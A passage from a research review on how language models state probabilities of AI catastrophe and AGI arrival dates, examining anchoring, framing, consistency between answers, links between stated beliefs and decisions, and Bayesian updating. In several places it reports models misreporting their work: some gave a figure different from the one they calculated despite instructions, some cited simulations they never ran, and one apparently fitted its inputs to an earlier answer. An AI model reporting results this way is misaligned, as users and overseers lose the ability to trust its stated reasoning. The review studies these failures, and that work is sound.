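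Jhang used 50 factual questions with known numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed the same anchor to an unrelated random-number generator in some prompts and to a reliable reference source in others.

Random anchors had almost no effect, as measured by the logarithmic index. The index was −0.03 for GPT-6.1 Sol (95% interval −0.16 to 0.09) and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). When the prompt called the source reliable, the indices were about 0.43 and 0.49, so both models gave the same number much more weight, as a good forecaster should.

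This may understate the effect of anchors on p(doom). An anchor need not affect an answer that a model has already learned, and Jhang's preliminary screening suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol had learned many of the answers in the test. There is no established probability of extinction for a model to learn. Jhang's anchors also differed by a factor of only 2.25, while 1% and 50% differ by a factor of 50. With an index of 0.09, which is within the interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5, changing the anchor from 1% to 50% would multiply the answer by 50^0.09 ≈ 1.4, enough to raise it from 8% to 11%.

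Jhang's results don't necessarily contradict Kraishan's. Jhang tested newer models and told them outright that the random numbers were random. Kraishan placed the anchors within business decisions, where a model might mistake them for relevant information.

An earlier number can affect models' answers in other tasks too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included information about a previous score. The prompt also presented the task as a revision, so the number alone may not explain the drop. When a user asks a model to reconsider its earlier p(doom) estimate, the conversation likewise contains both a previous number and a request to revise it.

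### The 2024 Claude calculation

In 2024, a user asked Claude Opus how likely a future superintelligence was to harm humanity if priorities didn't change. It answered 30–40%, and gave the same range when the user regenerated the reply. The user then asked it to calculate a precise number within that range.

The model multiplied an 80% chance that superintelligence is developed, a 60% chance of harm if precautions are insufficient, and a 70% chance that they are insufficient:

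0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6%.

This leaves out any harm that occurs despite sufficient precautions. The user, however, questioned the inputs, asking whether the model really expected a one-in-five chance that superintelligence would never be developed. The model raised the first input to 95%. It also lowered the third to 60%, on the grounds that people would take the problem more seriously as superintelligence approached. The new result was

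0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34.2%.

Changing only the first input would have raised the result from 33.6% to 39.9%. Lowering the third input to 58.9% would have brought it back to exactly 33.6%, and the model lowered it to 60%. The two changes almost cancelled out, which suggests that the model fitted its inputs to a number already in the conversation.

The coincidence is some evidence that the model fitted its inputs to the first result, but one this close could easily occur by chance in a single conversation. Suppose the model had raised the first input to 95% and then, without regard to the result, left each of the other two unchanged or moved it up or down by ten points. Of the nine possible combinations, five give a result between 30% and 40%, and two are within a point of 33.6%. If all nine were equally likely, and fitted inputs always gave an answer within a point of the first result, the match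 would be 4.5 times as likely with fitting as without it.

Another possible explanation is that the first calculation followed instructions, since the user had asked for a number between 30% and 40%. The model might also have had a fairly stable overall estimate and been less sure about the parts. People in that position sometimes adjust the parts to fit the whole, which isn't always a mistake.

Models sometimes change the numbers they gave earlier in a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the confidence that three models stated over five turns of conversation. On open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change across all questions.

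A better test of the Claude calculation would be to ask for the three inputs in fresh sessions, without mentioning an overall probability. If their product still averaged about 34%, there would be no need to assume that the model had fitted them to the earlier answer. If the product averaged 15% or 60%, it would be much more likely that the model had done so.

### A controlled test

To test anchoring on p(doom) and AGI dates directly, a researcher could keep the question the same and change only the sentence before it.

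| Condition | Before the p(doom) question | Before the AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Nothing | Nothing |
| No number | "A machine drew a raffle ticket." | "A machine drew a raffle ticket." |
| Random, low | "A machine drew raffle ticket 1." | "A machine drew raffle ticket 2030." |
| Random, high | "A machine drew raffle ticket 50." | "A machine drew raffle ticket 2060." |
| Expert, low | "An AI researcher's estimate is 1%." | "An AI researcher's estimate is 2030." |
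| Expert, high | "An AI researcher's estimate is 50%." | "An AI researcher's estimate is 2060." |

The question would need a defined event and, for p(doom), a deadline. Every run would need a fresh session with memory switched off, so that earlier anchors and answers aren't in the model's context. The "no number" condition checks whether an odd sentence about a raffle changes the answer by itself. Using several wordings and pairs of numbers would help, since a model might recognise a textbook anchoring experiment and behave differently.

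The main results would be one index for the random anchors and one for the expert anchors. Suppose the average p(doom) was 9% after raffle ticket 1 and 10% after ticket 50, but 7% and 17% after the two expert estimates. The indices would then be 0.02 and 0.20, suggesting that the model responds to evidence and largely ignores noise. If both indices were 0.20, the model would be giving a raffle ticket number as much weight as an expert's estimate. For dates, answers of 2034 and 2040 after anchors of 2030 and 2060 would give an index of 6/30 = 0.20.

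Measuring small effects takes many runs. A rough calculation from Kauk's data suggests that single p(doom) answers vary by about four percentage points. If so, 100 runs per condition would be enough to measure the difference between two averages to within about 1.1 points, and the index to within about 0.02. Six conditions and two questions would take 1,200 calls per model, which would cost about $13 at the average price Kauk paid. The variation in AGI dates is unknown, so a researcher would have to measure it before choosing the number of runs.

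We found no published test of this kind on p(doom) or AGI dates. Jhang's experiment is the closest in design, but its questions have known answers. Davide and colleagues gave 16 models a "base rate" of 1% with an AGI question. Every model was given the same number, so the study can't show how much the forecasts would have changed if the prompt had said 10%.

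## How the wording of the question changes the answer

A framing effect occurs when wording or format changes the answer to what is logically the same question. For example, "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" and "What is the chance that AI doesn't cause human extinction by 2100?" are logically equivalent, because the two answers must add up to 100%. Changing "by 2100" to "ever" makes a different question, so someone can consistently give a higher number.

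### Same question or different question?

| First wording | Second wording | How the answers should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by 2100 | The second is at least as high |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI at any time | The second is at least as high |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 if AGI arrives by then | The second is normally higher |
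| Risk as a percentage | Risk as "1 in X" | They match, so 5% is 1 in 20 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | Chance that it doesn't | They add up to 100% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | Chance of AGI by that year | The second is 50% |

Only a mismatch in the last three rows would be a framing effect. If a model gives 5% for extinction and 12% for extinction or disempowerment, the extra 7 points are its probability that people survive but permanently lose control. If it gives 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 1,000 when asked to fill in "1 in X", it has given the same event two probabilities that differ by a factor of 50.

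Two versions of a question can look equivalent but differ in meaning. A pandemic or an asteroid could also end the species, so the probabilities of "Humanity survives to 2100" and "AI causes extinction by 2100" need not add up to 100%. Answers of 90% for the first and 5% for the second would be consistent. Adding context also changes the question, as when Jhang presented the same information either as a fact or as something a person had said.

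### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The most extreme human example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its tournament. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

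The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, a factor of 750,000, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the new median for AI implies that it is a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the drop can't be attributed to the format alone. Tiny example probabilities could act as anchors, but they also show people what a number like 1 in 300,000 means. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the report, expected the drop to persist even with minimal examples. The commenter argued that people usually see "1 in X" used for rare events such as lottery wins, so one in a thousand feels like a high estimate, while 0.1% feels like a low one.

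Separating the two explanations would require four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X" form, and only one group in each pair would see the examples. In the percentage version, the lightning example would read 0.0003%.

Grace and colleagues discuss this result as a warning about their own survey, but think AI researchers' expertise and training with numbers might reduce the effect. Even a far smaller effect would matter, because a tenfold drop would take the researchers' median from 5% to 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

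### Tasks, occupations and dates

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. A smaller group of 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

Full automation of labor was forecast for 69 years after machines could do every task, and in the 2022 survey the gap was 104 years. This is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later.

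Grace and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to framing, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after one that asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupations". Some may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

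The assumption that science continues without major disruption probably can't explain the gap between the two forecasts alone. The forecast for full automation of labor was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. If both questions described the same event, and it had a 50% chance by 2047 without a major disruption, the chance of disruption would have to be at least 70% to bring the overall probability down to 15%, even if a disruption ruled the event out.

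The survey also contains a cleaner test, because it used two logically equivalent forms of the question about dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, gives typical wordings. One is "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", where HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, repeated for later years. The other is "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?", repeated for higher probabilities.

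In the 2023 survey, some people were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were asked in what year it would reach certain probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two versions equally. The first version alone would have given about 2057, and the second about 2040. Earlier surveys found a difference in the same direction. The years in the first version were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and seeing 50 years as an option may make a late date seem reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

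The survey's extinction questions produced a smaller reversal. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group estimated the probability of this happening through human inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

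Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same medians. Mentioning a specific mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. A third group answered the original question with a deadline of 100 years. Its mean was 14.4%, which should be lower than the mean without a deadline, and is, because the deadline excludes later outcomes.

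The participants also divided 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. They were told to assume that such machines will exist, which should raise the risk if anything, yet the mean was well below all three means from the direct questions. One reason may be that some participants consider permanent disempowerment less than extremely bad. Having to split 100% among several outcomes could also have lowered the figure.

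### Percentages, odds and opposites in models

No published study appears to have asked models for p(doom) both as a percentage and as "1 in X", or compared the two ways of asking for an AGI date, so the evidence comes from other topics.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models. The 100 questions covered subjects such as elections, the economy and the weather, and their answers became known in December 2024. The average forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9% across the prompts, and was 45.3% with a plain request for a percentage. The lowest average came from a prompt that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

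A second experiment, with six models and the same questions, found a larger gap. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asks for odds, produced an average probability of 50%, compared with 38.4% for a prompt that combined historical base rates with frequencies. The odds prompt was also less accurate than the plain one, with a Brier score 0.023 higher.

Other instructions in the odds prompt complicate the comparison of odds with percentages. The model also had to imagine a bet, think of two or three related statements and work out new odds if each were true. The last step called for an odds ratio and then a number between 0 and 100, which could confuse a model. The base-rate prompt required the model to look for historical precedents, and most unusual events have few.

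Most of these forecasts were far from the low range where p(doom) estimates usually fall. If a prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor at every probability, the change from 38.4% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6, would turn 10% into about 15%. The difference between the frequency prompt and the plain one would turn 10% into only about 9%. Nobody has tested this assumption.

One of the harmful prompts tested by Schoenegger and colleagues asked for Bayesian reasoning. It made forecasts significantly less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.030, and pushed them further from 50%, so they looked more decisive. This is relevant to the 2024 AGI study by Davide and colleagues, in which most models described their method as Bayesian updating.

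Jhang tested a change in wording closer to asking about risk instead of survival. Each problem gave either the success rates of two groups or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall success rate. For example, if 60% of people are in a group where 55% succeed and the rest are in a group where 25% succeed, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 25% = 43%. The answer is the same if the problem instead says that 45% and 75% fail.

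When four models answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average. The difference was zero when they were instructed to work through the arithmetic. In an earlier round, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b showed no gap when it gave a single estimate, while four models without reasoning showed gaps of 7 to 22 points on unusual answer scales such as 0 to 13. Working through the arithmetic removes the effect because the problem contains everything needed to calculate the answer. A question about extinction doesn't contain that information, so the words "survive" and "go extinct" could still lead a model to different considerations, even if it reasons at length.

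The answer scale also mattered. On problems that require Bayes' rule, asking for a number from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 raised the average error by 6.8 points after conversion to percentages. Kauk asked for p(doom) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more familiar than 0 to 13, but didn't test whether 0 to 100 would give the same results.

Wording can shift models' choices much further. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a shift of 64.5 points between equivalent prompts, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps of 28 to 66 points in two models. However, choosing an option is a different task from estimating a probability.

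### Do related forecasts fit together?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models sets of related forecasting questions, each in a separate query. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles. They counted a set as a failure if the model's answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed.

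| Rule | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two phrasings of one question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If one event implies another, the other is at least as likely | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The model failed on paraphrases almost as often as on opposites. This suggests that much of the inconsistency came from general instability between queries rather than trouble with the word "not". The implication rule only requires the answers to be in the right order, which helps explain why the model broke it less often.

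The best current models are more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared models' direct probabilities with those implied by their own answers to component questions, using the rule

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B).

The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the median was half a point or less for both. These weren't p(doom) questions, and answers to questions without numbers in them generally varied more with wording.

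*Latent Coherence* also separates noise, which averages out over several wordings, from a gap that remains when the question is asked again. The lasting gap was 0.28 for a Gemini model and 0.35 for a Claude Haiku model, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, a gap of 0.35 is the difference between 10% and about 13.6%.

Splitting a risk into parts can also change the total. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), each item had exactly one of three labels, so "not X" and "Y or Z" meant the same thing. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, gave the two wordings probabilities that differed by 10.6 points on average. Its probability for "Y or Z" was also 4.1 points lower than the sum of its separate answers for Y and Z. The gap was 13.7 points for Jev, a specialised decision model. Adding up a model's probabilities for rogue AI, misuse and accidents might therefore give a higher p(doom)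 than asking for the total. But the Qwen figures are token probabilities, which may behave differently from probabilities a model states.

A model can follow one rule of probability and break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that, in English, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A. A separate test checked whether their probabilities moved steadily in one direction as a quantity in the question increased. They moved the wrong way in 29% of cases for Opus and 33% for Sonnet. Similarly, the probability a model gives for AGI by a certain date should not fall as that date moves later.

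Translating a question also shouldn't change the forecast. On the same test, Gemini Flash 3's rate of reversals ranged from 32% in Chinese and Russian to 47% in Japanese. With only 72 pairs per language and ten languages to compare, some of that range is probably due to chance.

### Two polls with different questions

In Opper's *What is your p(doom)* poll, five models split between 26–50% and 1–10%. The poll offered eight ranges, from below 1% to above 99%, and four of them were above 50%. A model that tended to choose the middle of the list would therefore have given an answer much higher than Kauk's median of 10%. We can't tell whether this happened, because each model voted only once.

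In a larger Opper poll, models were told to build their own mathematical model of the risk from first principles, without using anyone else's estimate. The 49 answers ranged from about 1% to 64%, with a median of 21%.

The polls don't show that building a model raises or lowers p(doom), because they used different sets of models. The larger poll also asked about "castrophic/existential/suffering risks", which covers more than extinction and disempowerment. It set no deadline, so GPT-5.5 pro used 30 years, GLM 5 used 50 and DeepSeek R1 used a century.

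Models sometimes reported a different probability from the one they had calculated, although the instructions forbade changing the result. Grok 4 multiplied its inputs to get 7.8%, then added an unexplained "small term" for other scenarios and reported 12%. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and reported 7%.

GPT-5.5 pro's answer of 1% contains a bigger mistake. Its formula for the probability of catastrophe within *T* years was

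1 − exp(−*hCab* × (exp(*rT*) − 1) / *r*),

with *h* = 10⁻⁹, *C* = 10⁶, *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.20, *r* = 0.30 and *T* = 30. The part inside the outer exponential comes to −0.27, but the model wrote −0.01. Its own inputs therefore give a risk of about 24%, and its sensitivity checks start from the same wrong figure. A reader who trusted the 1% because it came with a formula would have been misled by a factor of 24.

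### A coherence check with numbers

The table shows two invented sets of answers. Every outcome except AGI is a harm caused by AI, and "disempowerment" means permanent disempowerment.

| Question | Answers that pass | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 10% |
| Disempowerment without extinction by 2100 | 7% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 12% | 8% |
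| Neither by 2100 | 88% | 85% |
| AGI by 2050 | 60% | 60% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2045 | 2055 |

In the first set, the probability of extinction rises with a later deadline and stays below the probability of extinction or disempowerment. The parts add up, since 5% + 7% = 12% and 12% + 88% = 100%. A 50% chance of AGI by 2045 is also consistent with a 60% chance by 2050.

No single answer in the second set looks strange, but together they break five rules:

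- Extinction by 2050 (12%) is more likely than extinction by 2100 (10%).
- Extinction (10%) is more likely than extinction or disempowerment (8%).
- The two separate outcomes add up to 15%, not 8%.
- The chances of some disaster and of neither add up to 93%.
- AGI has a 60% chance by 2050, but doesn't reach 50% until 2055.

Changing the 8% to 15% would fix three of the five problems. This suggests that the 8% is probably wrong, but it doesn't show that 15% is a good estimate of the risk.

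Small inconsistencies matter more near zero. Paleka and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite the probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. A model that gives extinction a probability of 10% and no extinction 85% scores 0.006 and passes. A model that gives them 1% and 94% scores 0.022 and fails, although both pairs add up to 95%. The missing five points are half of the first model's estimate of the risk and five times the second's.

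Passing these consistency checks is limited evidence that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the checks on opposites and paraphrases. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of up to 0.92 for the rule about conditional probabilities. This may be because stronger models do better on both consistency and accuracy. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

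A model can pass a consistency check more easily if it answers every question in one conversation, because it can see its earlier numbers and make the new ones fit. Jhang asked models for the probabilities of A, B and "A and B", either together or in separate calls. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability of "A and B" minus the probability of B was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate calls than in joint ones. Asking for p(doom) and related probabilities in separate sessions is therefore a harder test of consistency.

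Comparing a model's answers to two questions also requires asking each question many times. Suppose a model's answers average 7% for extinction by 2050 and 10% for extinction by 2100 over many runs, and single answers have a standard deviation of about four points, as the rough estimate from Kauk's data suggests. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 30% of single pairs will put the 2050 risk above the 2100 risk, even though the averages are in the right order. If each question is asked 25 times and the answers are averaged, fewer than 1% of comparisons will reverse the order.

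## Whether a model's answers and decisions fit a single degree of belief

Consistency checks compare a model's probabilities with each other, but a probability can also be tested against the model's choices. A model that gives extinction a 10% chance should recommend a precaution worth taking at any risk above 5%, and reject one worth taking only above 20%. If a single hidden degree of belief, or credence, predicts a model's answers and choices across many differently worded prompts, the model at least acts as if it holds that belief. Nobody appears to have run this test on p(doom) or AGI dates, so the evidence comes from other topics.

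### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three subjects:

- For kidney disease screening, it read the profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
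- For Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, it read what one of the other players could see and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- For social science, it read the materials for two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average response.

Each case had 16 prompts. One asked for a probability as a number, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked the model to choose between two actions, such as screening the patient or not. In the kidney prompts, the five ranges had boundaries at about 5%, 7.5%, 13% and 30%, so the models had to distinguish between low probabilities, the range where most estimates of p(doom) also fall.

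The method works in five steps:

1. Assume that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, for example.
2. Assume that the probability the model states varies randomly around *z*.
3. Assume that the chance *P* of the model choosing to act rises with *z*, following the formula below. Each of the 13 decisions has its own *a* and *b*, and *b* is always positive.
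4. Find the values that best fit the model's answers in about two thirds of the cases.
5. In cases that played no part in the fitting, hide some of the answers, infer *z* from the others, and predict the hidden ones.

The formula in the third step is

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

Suppose a model chooses to act half the time when *z* is 10%. If *b* is 2, it acts 18% of the time when *z* is 5% and 84% of the time when *z* is 20%. If *b* is 5, those figures become 2% and 98%, which is close to a fixed cutoff at 10%. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to using a fixed cutoff.

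The formulas need to be this simple because a single number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers. More flexible formulas could extract the answers from that number, so good predictions would be no evidence of a belief.

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and then the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases in which the model's real answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Weak models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

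Most users ask for one number, not 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the model's other answers. If *c*₁ is the concordance with the stated probability alone and *c*₂ is the concordance with all the other answers, the share of predictive value in the stated probability is

(*c*₁ − 0.5) / (*c*₂ − 0.5).

For example, scores of 0.87 and 0.90 would give 0.37/0.40 ≈ 93%. In the best models, the share was over 90%. This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability is connected to its other answers.

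But concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so a model that always stated twice the probability it acted on could still get a perfect score. Detecting that kind of mismatch requires decisions with known cutoffs.

### The same decision in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. For a given number *r*, the model had to do one of the following:

- act if the probability is at least 1/(*r* + 1);
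- accept or decline a bet that gains *r* points if the event is real and loses 1 point if it isn't;
- decide whether to act when a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm.

Someone who gives the event probability *p* gains *pr* − (1 − *p*) on average from the bet, which is zero when *p* = 1/(*r* + 1). In the form with costs, failing to act costs *pr* on average and acting costs 1 − *p*, and these are equal at the same *p*. All three forms therefore have the same cutoff for anyone who wants the best average result.

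If *r* = 9 and a model states 10%, its answer equals the cutoff of 1/10. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 points on average. When the model is given the losses instead, failing to act loses 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average, and acting also loses 0.9. The model can therefore make either choice in both cases without contradicting itself. Only the threshold instruction determines the choice, because "at least 10%" includes 10%.

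The other values of *r* are more informative for this model.

| *r* | Cutoff | Average gain from the bet at 10% | Consistent choice for a model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.7 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | −0.5 | Decline |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | Either |
| 19 | 5% | +1.0 | Accept |

Accepting at *r* = 4 or declining at *r* = 19 would conflict with the stated 10%, although one such choice is weak evidence. If the model's estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points, as the rough calculation from Kauk's data suggests for p(doom), it will fall below 5% in about one run in ten and exceed 20% in fewer than one in a hundred.

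Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability cutoff each model used in each form of the decision. Weaker models used different cutoffs for equivalent decisions, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in the other two forms. In the strongest models, these framing effects largely disappeared and the cutoffs were close to the instructed ones. Avoiding bets isn't necessarily a mistake, since a cautious person might decline a bet that is slightly favourable on average.

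A weak model's stated 10% can therefore be useful for ranking cases even if the model doesn't act on it as a 10% chance.

### Estimates that form during reasoning

A model's estimates can also vary between runs because its reasoning varies. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each subject, without yet asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which produced 750 answers per model in each subject.

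About half the variance among answers to the same case came from the reasoning that preceded them. If the same were true of p(doom), a run-to-run standard deviation of four points would combine a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from the reasoning with another of about 2.8 points from everything after it, since variances add (2.8² + 2.8² ≈ 4²). No one has measured the split for p(doom), and neither of these models is among the strongest in the study.

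The model's answers generally predicted its decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value. The model therefore seems to start from a general leaning and reach a somewhat different estimate in each conversation. If it answers 6% in one chat and acts on 12% in another, it isn't necessarily ignoring its own belief.

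### When bets and stated probabilities disagree

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker connection between models' probabilities and their choices. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events on Metaculus. They then showed the models the Metaculus forecast, presented as a market price, and had them bet.

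A model that gives an event a 30% chance when the price is 40% should bet against it. Each model's bets matched its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. The bets themselves were fairly consistent, going the same way about 85–90% of the time in two versions of the task that valued winnings differently.

Random variation could explain some of the mismatches. Suppose a model's estimate averages 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the price is 12%. Its estimate is below the price in about 69% of runs. If it makes a fresh estimate when it bets, the stated probability and the bet will agree 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57% of the time. But such variation can't reduce agreement below 50%, so it can't explain why the GPT models usually bet against their stated beliefs.

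The market price is another complication, because the prompt told the models that the market was fair. A model that moved its estimate partway toward the price would still bet on the same side, but one that fully accepted the price would have no reason to prefer either side. Smolin and Wilder's bets are a cleaner test because they included no market price.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses to decide about a patient, then adding its decision to that probability shouldn't improve a prediction of the true diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only 20 of them with it. If those 20 have heart disease more often than the other 80, the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities left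 out.

The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model setup and task failed the statistical test, but some failures were small. Adding the model's decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

The decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and reversed in only one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a perfect result wouldn't rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated model was deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

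Wilder worked on both this study and the one with 16 outputs, and the results are compatible. The later study also checked whether decisions contained information about the outcome beyond the hidden number inferred from all 16 answers, and found little in highly capable models. But that hidden number should capture more information than a single stated probability does.

### Changing a probability after new evidence

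A belief should also change in response to evidence by the amount Bayes' theorem requires. For example, a model might give a claim a 10% probability and rate a piece of evidence as three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). The evidence should then triple the model's odds, which raises the probability to 25%.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' updates with those Bayes' theorem requires, given the models' own starting probabilities and likelihoods. They call the difference the "information processing gap". Some ways of having a model use evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task than the exact calculation.

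A rule of thumb can give a more accurate answer than Bayes' theorem if the model misjudges the evidence. In the example above, if the correct likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 3, the answer should be about 14%. A model that answers 15% contradicts its own likelihoods, but it is closer to the correct answer than a model that uses them and gets 25%. So when a model doesn't follow Bayes' theorem, this shows that some of its numbers conflict, but not that its final estimate is the wrong one.

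Pal and colleagues found much larger failures. They showed a model part of a medical record, read off the probability that it would answer "T" for diabetic, and then revealed the rest. The average squared difference between the model's new probability and the one given by Bayes' rule was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points) and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models (about 33–50 points). Six of the seven models predicted the diagnosis less accurately with the full record than with part of it.

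The models in that test had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which seems to matter a great deal. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave all the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. Five models did poorly when they answered immediately, but the three that could also reason first gave nearly exact answers when they did. Their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

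A harder version required a computer simulation. Without the tools to run one, models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers became nearly correct once it could run code. A model without tools might likewise cite a simulation it never ran to support a p(doom) estimate.

The protein task is much easier than a forecast in one respect, because the prompt supplies the likelihoods. Nobody can tell a model exactly how likely a new AI treaty is in worlds that end in extinction and in worlds that don't. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models, which have had no post-training, and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently, though a model that updates consistently will still forecast badly if its likelihoods are poor.

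### Probabilities that lose money whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable Dutch book against each of 15 models.

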